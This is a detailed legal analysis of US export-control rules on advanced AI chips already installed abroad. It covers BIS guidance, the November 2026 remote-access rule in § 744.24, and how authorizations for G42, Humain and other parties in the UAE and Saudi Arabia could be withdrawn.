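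According to the guidance, it did need a license. BIS says the requirement for these buyers predated the AI Diffusion Rule and so had never stopped applying. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on June 17, confirmed that the guidance covers 3A090.a chips and everything containing them, including complete servers.

If BIS is right, sales of this kind without a license or license exception were violations, and the chips were already running. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing".

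Guidance does not normally prohibit anything, but General Prohibition Ten may explain the words "because of this guidance." By announcing that these sales had needed a license, BIS gave operators knowledge of possible violations, and that knowledge could have made it unlawful to keep running the chips. The four permitted activities also match four of the acts that General Prohibition Ten forbids. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* similarly treats the guidance as apparent relief from that prohibition.

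"Until further notice" implies that BIS thinks it could withdraw the relief and leave these operators unable to run their chips lawfully. But these chips had, in BIS's view, arrived in violation of the EAR, and General Prohibition Ten already restricts the use of such chips by anyone who knows about the violation. In the guidance, BIS does not claim a similar power over chips that arrived lawfully.

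The relief is vague. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor gave a timeline. The term could mean only an independent landlord that houses someone else's servers, or it could include the Chinese-owned subsidiary that bought them. Baker McKenzie think it could cover several types of company in the data center business, and advise operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on clients or add capacity. BIS did not promise a wind-down period or explain what form the further notice would take.

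The list of permitted activities omits selling, financing and transporting the chips, so a bank that lends against the servers has no clear protection. "Disposal" might include a sale, but a careful operator would ask first. It is also unclear whether a general statement like this counts as "valid authorization" under ECRA, because § 764.5(g) describes permission that someone requests for particular goods. An operator that BIS punished for relying on the guidance would at least have a strong argument that the punishment was unfair. The guidance gives the seller much less reassurance, since its next paragraph refers readers to the rules on self-disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's description of the arrangement as a "limited temporary reprieve" seems right.

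According to Morrison Foerster, a rule BIS introduced in November, § 744.24(b)(3), requires data centers that already provided significant computing power to companies with Chinese or similar parents to obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue those services. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The stated consequence is losing access to future chips, not a duty to turn off the installed ones. The firm also calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". They still matter to operators, because if BIS is right that an earlier deployment broke the rules, General Prohibition Ten applies to the chips in it.

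### Continued use, case by case

The table assumes that the owner, site and customers stay the same and that BIS has given no individual permission. The answers are readings of the text, not court rulings.

| How the chips arrived | Is continued use unlawful? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful export; BIS later revokes the license, which has no shutdown condition | Probably not | No provision forbids it |
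| Lawful export; the license requires a shutdown on revocation | Yes, once the deadline in the condition passes | General Prohibition Nine; § 764.2(a) |
| Void license, for a delivery that needed one | Yes, once the operator knows of the false statement | General Prohibition Ten; § 764.2(e) |
| Lawful export; the operator later breaches a reporting or security condition | The breach is unlawful; on a literal reading, so is use once the operator knows of the breach | General Prohibition Nine for the breach; Ten for the use |
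| Smuggled chip | Yes, once the operator knows | General Prohibition Ten; § 764.2(e) |
| Unlicensed sale covered by the May 2026 guidance | BIS does not require a "bona fide" operator to stop for now | General Prohibition Ten, subject to the guidance |

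## When does a new owner, user or remote customer require a new license?

Most operators will have a change of owner, site or customers during the life of their chips. Such a change brings installed chips back under a license requirement only if it is a reexport or an in-country transfer and the EAR requires a license for the new place, user or use.

Whether a change of owner, user or remote customer requires a new license depends on the rules in force on the day of the change. A Saudi operator that sells servers to a Saudi buyer needs a license because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4. A German operator that sells to a German buyer generally doesn't need one, though the sale is also an in-country transfer. A Malaysian operator that received its chips without a license in 2025 now generally needs one to sell them within Malaysia.

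It is often harder to tell whether a change is a transfer at all. In the table, a "D:5 company" is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates.

| Change | Reexport or in-country transfer? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of servers to a local company that will run them | In-country transfer | Clear from the definition |
| Sale to a bank that leases them back to the same operator | Probably neither | Inference |
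| Lease of whole servers to a company that takes control of them | Probably an in-country transfer | Inference |
| Move to another building in the same country | Neither, if user and use stay the same | Fairly clear, but the license may restrict the site |
| Move to another country | Reexport | Settled |
| Sale of the operator's shares | Probably neither | Inference, and BIS could dispute it |
| New kind of work for the chips | In-country transfer if the end use changes | Clear in principle, unclear in degree |
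| New cloud customer that is a D:5 company, above the threshold in § 744.24 | In-country transfer | Stated in the November 2026 rule |
| Other new cloud customers | Usually neither | BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 |

### Sales, leases and moves

BIS's definition of an in-country transfer, in § 734.16, does not mention ownership, so selling the servers to a bank that immediately leases them back probably doesn't count as one. The special rule on transferring ownership of satellites supports this reading, since BIS would hardly need it if a change of title always mattered. If the operator later defaults and the bank gives the servers to another company, the end user changes at that point.

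With a lease, the issue is who uses the chips. A tenant that takes over the racks, installs its own software and decides what runs on them looks like an end user, while someone who rents a few hours through a website does not. A customer that rents an entire hall for five years and controls it remotely falls between the two. It never physically handles the servers, but it is their only user, so BIS would have a good case for calling it the end user.

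Moving chips across a border is a reexport, even if the same company owns both data centers. A move within the same country is not a transfer if the user and use stay the same, but the operator should still check its license, which may name the site or require particular security there.

A new license requirement can also arise partway through a deal. Under BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), BIS can inform a party that one of several weapons-related controls applies to its transaction. If an in-country transfer is already in transit at that point, the party must get a license before completing it.

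### A new parent company

Suppose a Chinese company buys all the shares of a Thai data center operator. The operator remains the same legal person and runs the same chips for the same customers. Under the wording of § 734.16, neither the end user nor the end use has changed, so the purchase is probably not an in-country transfer.

BIS could reply that its rules do depend on who a company's parent is. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a license for one class of advanced chips when they are "destined to" most countries for a D:5 company, and BIS gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad. After the purchase, the Thai operator fits that description. But "destined" describes goods on their way somewhere, which suggests that the requirement applies to the operator's next delivery and not to the chips it already has.

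A new Chinese parent may well be a problem for the next delivery. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners wherever those customers operate. A vendor that follows this advice will find the new parent before shipping again.

### New work for the same chips

A change of end use is an in-country transfer even if the user stays the same, but § 734.16 does not specify how large the change must be. An operator that told BIS it would provide "commercial AI services" can probably switch from weather models to chatbots without changing the end use. It would be harder to argue that the end use is unchanged if the operator had described its purpose as weather forecasting.

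Whether a change in how chips are used counts as an in-country transfer matters most in places such as Saudi Arabia, where any such transfer of advanced chips generally needs a license. In Germany, switching chips from running weather models to running chatbots would generally need no license even if it counted as a transfer.

### Why renting out computing power was not an export

A cloud customer sends data to a machine and gets results back. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that providing this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

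Even under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions was exporting them. A US person also needed a license to provide a service that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

BIS also said that if a computer was exported with restrictions on who could access it, those restrictions still applied when the owner used it to provide a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. But they did not apply if the cloud pooled many systems and nobody could tell which one a customer was using. A license condition that bars certain customers from "the licensed chips" could be hard to apply today for the same reason. A safer condition would bar the operator from serving those customers anywhere in the data center.

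BIS applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concluded that this use involves no export of software, even if the user is a foreign government, though it might involve an export of technology.

Both opinions concerned what passes from the provider to the customer. They did not address whether a new customer might change the end use of the provider's own hardware, so BIS could still regulate cloud services through controls on the chips.

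### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

BIS first used that room in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on May 13, 2025 as an update to its earlier opinions. The statement describes three activities that may need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau
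- making an in-country transfer of chips that a cloud provider already has, for the same purpose
- providing support or services for such training as a US person

In each case, the person must also know that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user, or one connected with weapons of mass destruction. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not meet this condition by itself. The statement also covers only training, which BIS defines as feeding large amounts of data into a model while using algorithms to improve it, so it does not cover running a finished model.

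For chips already in a provider's possession, the statement refers to use by "the transferee", even though the chips never leave the provider. It doesn't specify whether the transferee is the customer or the provider. If it is the customer, renting computing power transfers the chips to a new end user, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. If it is the provider, only the end use has changed.

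The statement still had practical force. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS's May 2025 guidance documents set new expectations about knowledge and customer checks, although they were not regulations. BIS warned companies not to blind themselves to the facts, and said it might put foreign parties on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) identifies the growing emphasis on the full definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, as the most important enforcement trend. A provider that deliberately avoids asking what a Chinese military institute is training may therefore have enough knowledge under that definition to need a license.

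### What § 744.24 covers

The November 2026 rule adds § 744.24, which can require a license even when there is no military purpose, and for running models as well as training them.

In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS. The rule also uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older rules use "AI". BIS attributes this to an executive order, and the new term does not change which chips the rule covers.

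Morrison Foerster sets out the main elements:

- **Items.** The section covers chips in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, as well as computers in 4A090, related ".z" items, and associated software and technology.
- **Transaction.** There must be an export, reexport or in-country transfer, anywhere in the world.
- **Knowledge.** The person making the transaction must know, at that time, that the items will be used in a data center that provides significant computing power to or for D:5 companies.
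- **Amount.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data center or across linked ones.

The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by selling capacity to a reseller that serves a Chinese developer. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

The knowledge test applies at the time of each transaction, so responsibility can move from the vendor to the operator. Suppose a vendor ships chips to a Japanese data center in January with no sign that the data center will serve Chinese customers. In June the operator agrees to provide 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company. The January shipment remains lawful, but the June change is an in-country transfer and needs a license. BIS requires the data center's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, to obtain it. Morrison Foerster explains that this duty applies whether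 or not the person holding the chips took part in the original export.

The operator must now find out who its customers are. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The license requirement is narrower, since it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese investor's 10 percent stake in a French customer is a reason to look more closely, but it does not by itself make the customer a D:5 company.

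Section 744.24 could also affect the sale of the Thai operator's shares. If the operator uses more than the threshold amount of computing power for its own work, its data center starts serving a D:5 company on the day the Chinese buyer takes over. BIS could call that a change of end use, even though the chips still do the same work. BIS's argument would be weaker if the operator served only Thai customers and did no work of its own, because the computing power would still go to those customers.

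### The threshold in chips

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

A data center reaches the threshold when it provides D:5 companies with about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of total processing performance (TPP), about 380 chips with twice the H100's TPP would also reach it.

The figure refers to the computing power that D:5 companies can use, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 10,000 H100s could provide 500 of them (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese customer and stay below the threshold. If it provided 500 each to two unrelated Chinese customers, the total would be 15.8 million TPP. BIS refers in the preamble to access for "an entity", which might suggest a separate limit for each customer, but the word "aggregate" in the threshold seems to imply a combined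 limit, so a careful operator would add them.

Linked data centers also count together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka, each site provides 6.32 million TPP. Together they provide 12.64 million, so the operator needs a license if the sites are linked. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 companies from the rest.

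TPP measures speed, so the threshold seems to limit how much computing power customers can use at once, not how much they use over time. On that reading, a Chinese company could rent 759 H100s all year without triggering § 744.24, but renting 2,000 for a single weekend would exceed the threshold, even though the year-long rental would provide nearly 70 times as many chip-hours. Peak computing power may therefore be a poor measure of how much training a customer can do, although large training runs need many chips working together. In pooled clouds, a customer's share can change from minute to minute, so the safest figure to count is the most that the customer's contract and the system's settings allow.

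### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad to rank products without triggering § 744.24. If it uses 1,000 of them to train a general-purpose chatbot, the exception no longer covers those chips, which exceed the threshold on their own. The operator may have no way to notice the change. The company that asked for the BIS opinion in 2009 said cloud providers could not see which applications their customers ran. An operator that wants to rely on the exception will need a contractual promise about use and a way to check it, such as reviewing how jobs are distributed across the chips. Even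 then, a language model that also recommends products may be hard to classify.

### Ninety days for existing services

Under section 744.24(b)(3), data centers that were already providing more than the threshold amount to D:5 companies must get a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule could be read as a ban on continuing the service without a license, because it uses the word "must" and BIS put it in the part of the EAR that contains end-use controls. BIS could argue that an operator that continues the service after the deadline without a license violates the regulations, like anyone else who ignores a license requirement.

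The phrase "or face future export restrictions" is better read as a warning to operators about later supply. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips makes no transfer that a license could authorize, and the only consequence BIS states concerns future exports. For a data center that starts serving D:5 companies after receiving its chips, BIS instead says that someone "will be required to obtain a license" and gives no alternative. If continuing an old service were equally unlawful, BIS would have had little reason to add the phrase about future restrictions. This is an inference from the wording, and BIS may take a different view.

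The warning matters little to an operator that has all the chips it needs and much more to one that plans to expand. It also protects only the service that existed before publication. If a Chinese customer had 1,000 H100s in October and the operator adds another 1,000 in March, the added chips have a new end use and need a license. The same is probably true if the operator moves the original 1,000 to a domestic customer for six months and then returns them to the Chinese customer. It is less clear whether renewing a contract on the same terms requires a license. The end use stays the same, but BIS might treat the new contract as a new decision to transfer.

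An operator that wants to comply could still miss the deadline, because it must "obtain" a license within 90 days and applying for one may not be enough. The application would also give BIS a detailed account of services that the agency may already consider unlawful. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day savings clause, but it covers qualifying shipments already on their way, not existing services.

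An operator whose only D:5 customers use recommender systems probably does not have to meet the deadline. In the preamble, BIS states the exception immediately after the 90-day requirement and applies it to "the license requirement" in general.

### Were the earlier services already unlawful?

The assertions that Morrison Foerster calls contestable are about earlier deployments that gave D:5 companies remote access. In the preamble, BIS calls § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" because a license was already required to supply advanced chips "for" D:5 companies.

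If the word "for" covers a customer that only rents computing power, a Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant may have needed a license as early as November 2023. General Prohibition Ten would then restrict use of the chips by anyone who knew of the violation.

BIS's own documents, starting with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, give operators good grounds to disagree. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a license. BIS's May 2025 statement also required knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, which is hard to explain if every large Chinese tenant already triggered a license requirement. The example in § 744.23(a)(3) is a Chinese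 cloud provider that runs the chips itself, not a foreign provider with Chinese customers.

BIS's argument is strongest when a Chinese tenant chose the chips, financed them and had exclusive use of the data hall. Such chips are naturally described as "for" the tenant, who may have been the real end user from the start. The argument is much weaker for a shared cloud that Chinese companies started using after the chips arrived.

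Section 744.24 is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Companies could also ask whether an operator may keep providing its service while an application is pending.

### Regulating chips that do not move

With § 744.24, BIS has shown that it can restrict an installed chip even when there is no new shipment and no existing license to revoke. It does this by defining a new end use and requiring a license to begin it. BIS could do the same for other customers or other kinds of work, and the restriction would cover chips that entered a country freely years earlier.

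This method works less well on an operator that is already doing what BIS wants to stop, because there is no change that BIS could call a transfer. For those operators, BIS instead used its control over the supply of future chips. This choice is modest evidence that BIS doubts its power to forbid continued use directly, though it may have preferred a gentler transition.

Revoking a license adds little to this control. Under § 744.24, a Saudi operator needs a license to start providing 1,000 H100s to a Chinese chatbot developer, whether or not BIS has revoked the license under which the chips arrived.

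## What do the UAE and Saudi authorizations require, and how could they be withdrawn?

AI chips for Saudi Arabia need licenses, which BIS can revoke. In the UAE, approved buyers have not needed a license since July 10, 2026. To withdraw that permission, BIS would have to remove a buyer from a published list or, for two Emirati companies, let their approval expire on April 6, 2027. Neither removal nor expiry would by itself require anyone to switch off chips that have already arrived. The conditions on the earlier licenses are mostly secret, and the July rule may have ended some of them.

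### The authorizations in order

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. In a November 2025 post about its Emirati investments, Microsoft said it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s under those licenses. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s.

The Commerce Department later authorized two regional companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) dates the announcement to November 19, 2025. G42 is an Emirati AI company in which Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

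| Date | Recipient | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft in the UAE | Licenses that brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, supplied as GB300s |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 in the UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
| November 19, 2025 | Humain in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
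| July 10, 2026 | Approved entities in the UAE | No license needed; no limit on quantity in the rule |

Microsoft's figures look larger than G42's only because they are counted in an older chip, the A100. A GB300 is roughly eight times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Microsoft doesn't specify how it converted its figures, but if it used that ratio, the September licenses covered about 7,500 GB300s. G42's 35,000 GB300s would equal about 280,000 A100s.

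Commerce's November 2025 announcement gives the only official figure cited here for Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* also puts Humain's approval at 35,000 chips. Humain has since announced larger plans, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that the new capacity includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer.

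A purchase plan doesn't authorize exports, though. At roughly 2 kilowatts per GB300, including its share of the server and cooling, 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips. That exceeds the November approval, so Humain probably needs more licenses or already has unannounced ones. The license requirement applies in Saudi Arabia even when the customer is American.

### What is public about the conditions

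Commerce made the November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals. Commerce also promised to monitor compliance on an ongoing basis, which implies that at least some duties continue after delivery.

Microsoft says the conditions on its first licenses cover cybersecurity, national security and other technology matters, and it calls those on its September 2025 licenses "updated and stringent". Microsoft and G42 also have a binding agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that covers physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reports that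 G42 governs its chips through a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment.

Humain gave American officials detailed guarantees before its approval, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said one was that Humain would not buy equipment from Huawei. It isn't clear whether BIS made this a license condition. If it did, buying Huawei equipment would violate the license. If Humain only stated its intention, the question might instead be whether it had to tell BIS that its plans had changed.

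Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* describes talks on American oversight of the chips inside Saudi facilities and limits on what Humain may use them for. The magazine gives no source for this, so the article is weak evidence of what the licenses contain.

Several terms that matter after a revocation are not public:

- whether the operator must stop using the chips, return them or destroy them if BIS gives notice
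- which customers the operator may not serve, and whether the limit applies to the licensed chips or the whole site
- how often the operator must report, and whether American officials may inspect the site
- who holds each license, how many chips have arrived under it and when it expires

In January 2026 Soliman urged the government to publish the security and reporting requirements.

### Why the licenses are secret

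ECRA (section 4820(h) in the U.S. Code) requires the government to withhold information that it obtains in connection with a license application. This covers the application, the license and any information about the decision, even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce may release the information after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

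The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also demand the records and see them without a committee vote. Confidential material can be published only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

Both steps have happened with licenses for China. In December 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded records on planned sales of Nvidia's H200. The material they can demand includes license conditions, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on November 19, 2026 to publish records of BIS's China approvals. The committee calls this the most detailed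 public disclosure in ECRA's history. The same procedure could be used to make the Gulf licenses public.

The confidentiality rule applies to the government and Congress. It doesn't expressly stop a company from publishing its own license, and Microsoft has disclosed its chip totals. A license condition or a contract might still forbid disclosure.

### Published terms as a guide

BIS has published what it asks for in two other settings. This indicates the agency's concerns but doesn't show what the Gulf licenses contain.

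In 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user program to data centers. A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS approves in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a separate license for each sale. BIS asked data center applicants about their owners, customers, suppliers, and physical and network security, and required them to accept reporting duties and on-site reviews by American officials. An operator in the Gulf could expect similar questions, because a data center that shares its chips with remote customers poses the same risks under either a license or a general approval.

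The other guide is the January 2026 policy on China, which BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. EconoTimes sets out what applicants had to show to sell the H200 and similar chips:

- the exports would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers
- the Chinese buyer had procedures for compliance and for screening its customers
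- an independent tester in the United States had examined the product

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the testing was meant to verify performance and security. Testing in the United States also gives BIS a chance to stop the chips before export, which it would not have if they shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to the buyer. Of the three requirements, only customer screening clearly concerns what the buyer does after delivery. None of them requires the buyer to switch off the chips if BIS withdraws the license, although individual licenses may contain further requirements. Inquisitr quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

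The released China records also show why conditions are hard to judge from outside. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, yet some of Nvidia's applications named companies that the committee's chairman suspects of being smuggling fronts. Outsiders can't yet even compare the Gulf applications with what later emerged about the parties.

### Supplement No. 8

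The July 2026 rule replaced individual licenses with a list of approved entities for part of the Emirati market. Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 divides these entities into three classes, and the Federal Register text gives each class a different scope. In the table, "STA" means License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods.

| Class | Who is in it | What they may receive | Expiry |
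|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government | Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | AI chips license-free; other eligible items under STA | None stated |
| Named Emirati companies | G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | AI chips license-free | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Named American companies and their subsidiaries | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | AI chips license-free; other eligible items under STA | None stated |

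The government class excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies. BIS extends approval to the American companies' subsidiaries but uses no such general wording for G42. A G42 subsidiary other than the one named should therefore ask BIS before relying on its parent's approval.

The ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the approved list. Suppose Core42 buys servers for a hall that an unlisted Emirati bank will control and use. The bank is an end user, so the shipment needs a license even though Core42 does not need one for its own servers. A party that only pays for the servers or forwards them does not have to be on the list.

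Once an entity is on the list, Supplement No. 8 sets no limit on the number of chips and no published security or reporting duties for them. License Exception STA has terms and recordkeeping duties, but they apply to goods shipped under that exception, which approved entities don't need for AI chips. The Emirati companies and government may have made separate commitments to the United States.

A note in the supplement says that the Emirati companies may receive items at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to License Exception STA, although neither company has approval to use it. BIS presumably meant the note to cover the chips as well. If so, G42 can put new chips in any of its Emirati data centers without asking BIS to approve the site.

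### Who still needs a license in the UAE

Everyone outside the three classes, including an ordinary Emirati cloud company, still needs a license to receive advanced AI chips. The requirement also covers transfers within the country, so an approved company that receives chips without a license can't resell them to an unlisted company there without one.

BIS says it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, for chips and servers going to the UAE. These exports still require a license application, and BIS could later revoke any license it grants.

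BIS expressly states in the rule that approved entities also remain subject to the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 of the EAR. For example, G42 needs a license, despite being on the list, to provide a Chinese AI developer with more computing power than § 744.24 allows. A transaction involving a company on the Entity List or a forbidden weapons use would also need a license. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the listed companies no longer need licenses for AI chips and servers. That is right for ordinary deliveries, but Part 744 can still require a license for particular uses and customers.

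A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company.

The Defense Department has no named role in this procedure. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (Part 750 of the EAR) allows Defense, Energy and State to review license applications and appeal decisions they oppose, in some cases up to the President. Under the list, those departments lose a formal opportunity to object to each sale.

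The list makes approvals more visible because BIS publishes the names of approved companies and the scope of their approvals. But ECRA's confidentiality rule also covers requests for advisory opinions and BIS's answers, so outsiders may not see what a company promised in return for approval.

### What happens on April 6, 2027

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS explains in the rule's introduction that the companies will need to apply to keep their status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by that date.

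The supplement does not define a U.S. company, so it is unclear whether G42 would qualify by moving its headquarters to the United States, setting up an American parent or selling a majority of its shares to Americans. The introduction implies that a business that becomes a U.S. company in time need not apply, but the supplement contains no such exception. Under its wording, the approval expires unless BIS gives notice, even if G42 has become a U.S. company, so G42 would be wise to get that notice in writing.

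A company that wants a decision and notification by April 6 should submit its request by March 2, since the 30 days and the further five days would then end on April 6. BIS may need more time to publish a new entry. A supplier that expects to need a license instead should apply by January 6, because BIS has up to 90 days to resolve the application or refer it to the President. Some delays don't count toward the 90 days.

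In July, G42's suppliers stopped needing the licenses approved in November 2025, but the rule did not cancel them. A supplier could presumably use its license after April 6 if the license has not expired and covers chips not yet shipped. To stop all deliveries, BIS would then have to revoke the license as well as let the listing lapse. If G42 became an American company, that could complicate use of the license, because a change in the ownership or legal status of someone named on a license can require a new application.

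The rule makes no special provision for chips that G42 or Core42 receive before their approval expires. It doesn't require the companies to register the chips, shut them down or apply for permission to keep them. A lawful delivery does not become a violation when an approval expires, so the same operator can probably keep using the chips lawfully for the same purpose.

The expiry would affect later changes in use or ownership, however. While G42 is approved, it can generally change what its chips are used for without a license, unless Part 744 requires one. After April 6, the license requirement for transfers within the UAE would apply to G42 again, so a change of end use could need a license. G42 could still sell its servers to Microsoft for Microsoft's own use, because the approval that matters is that of the new consignee and end users, but Microsoft could not sell servers to G42 on the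 same basis.

Software keys could become a problem sooner, because a new key needs a license whenever the chip it unlocks would need one. G42's older chips might be in a better position than those it received under the July rule, because a license for a chip also covers its keys.

The rule also has no grace period for goods in transit when the approval expires. A supplier could argue that an export was lawful if the goods left before the deadline, but delivering before April 6 or obtaining a license would be safer.

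### Did the July rule end the old license conditions?

Section 750.7(i) may have ended license conditions on chips Microsoft and G42 received before July 10. The provision ends certain license conditions when the licensed items "can be exported or reexported without a license". Since July 10, suppliers have been able to ship the same chips to Microsoft or G42 in the UAE without a license.

Suppose the license for Microsoft's first 21,500 A100 equivalents required quarterly reports to BIS. A shipment to Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary under the July rule would not require these reports, because the supplement doesn't call for them. On the most natural reading, Microsoft would no longer have to report on the older chips either. It would still have to obey Part 744 and any other rule that applies without a license.

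The more sensible test under § 750.7(i) is whether the same shipment, to the same parties, would need a license today. BIS could object that the chips have not become license-free, since most Emirati companies still need a license to receive them. But almost any item subject to the EAR needs a license for some destination, recipient or use, so § 750.7(i) would achieve very little if it applied only when an item needed no license for anyone.

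The parties named on the old license therefore matter. If Microsoft's license named only Microsoft and its subsidiaries as end users, the argument for release is good. If it also named an unlisted Emirati company that uses some of the chips, a new shipment for that company would need a license, and the conditions on those chips should continue. Outsiders can't check who was named because the license is secret.

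G42's approval may last only until April 6. If § 750.7(i) released G42 from the conditions in July, it is unclear whether they would return when the approval expires. Under that provision, the parties are "no longer bound" when items become eligible, and the provision has no mechanism for binding them again, which favors G42. BIS could respond that the release lasts only as long as the eligibility, but it would have to read that limit into the text.

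All of this is inference, because BIS did not discuss existing licenses or § 750.7(i) in the July rule. The licenses might also contain a clause that continues their conditions after a rule change, which would raise the question of whether that clause can override § 750.7(i). An operator that stops reporting will have violated its license if the inference is wrong, so it should ask BIS first.

Section 750.7(i) ends license conditions but not private contracts, so Microsoft could still hold G42 to the security and customer checks in their agreement.

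Section 750.7(i) does not release Humain from its license conditions. Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4 and Humain is not exempt, so a shipment to it still needs a license.

### How BIS would withdraw permission in each country

BIS can begin withdrawing the Saudi authorization simply by using § 750.8 to revoke a supplier's license to ship to Humain. This stops the remaining deliveries, but Humain can probably keep running the chips it has unless a shutdown clause or a violation prevents it.

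Revoking an old license would have little effect on an approved entity in the UAE, because suppliers could still ship to it under the July rule. BIS would first have to remove the entity from the list.

| Recipient | What BIS would withdraw | Effect on future deliveries | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | The supplier's license | They stop until BIS grants a new license | Existing conditions probably continue |
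| G42 or Core42 | The listing, or BIS lets it lapse | They need a license | No shutdown duty in the rule; later changes of use may need a license |
| One of the eight American companies | The listing | They need a license | The same as for G42 |
| Emirati government agencies | The government class, in whole or in part | They need a license | The same as for G42 |
| An unlisted Emirati company | The supplier's license | They stop until BIS grants a new license | Existing conditions probably continue |

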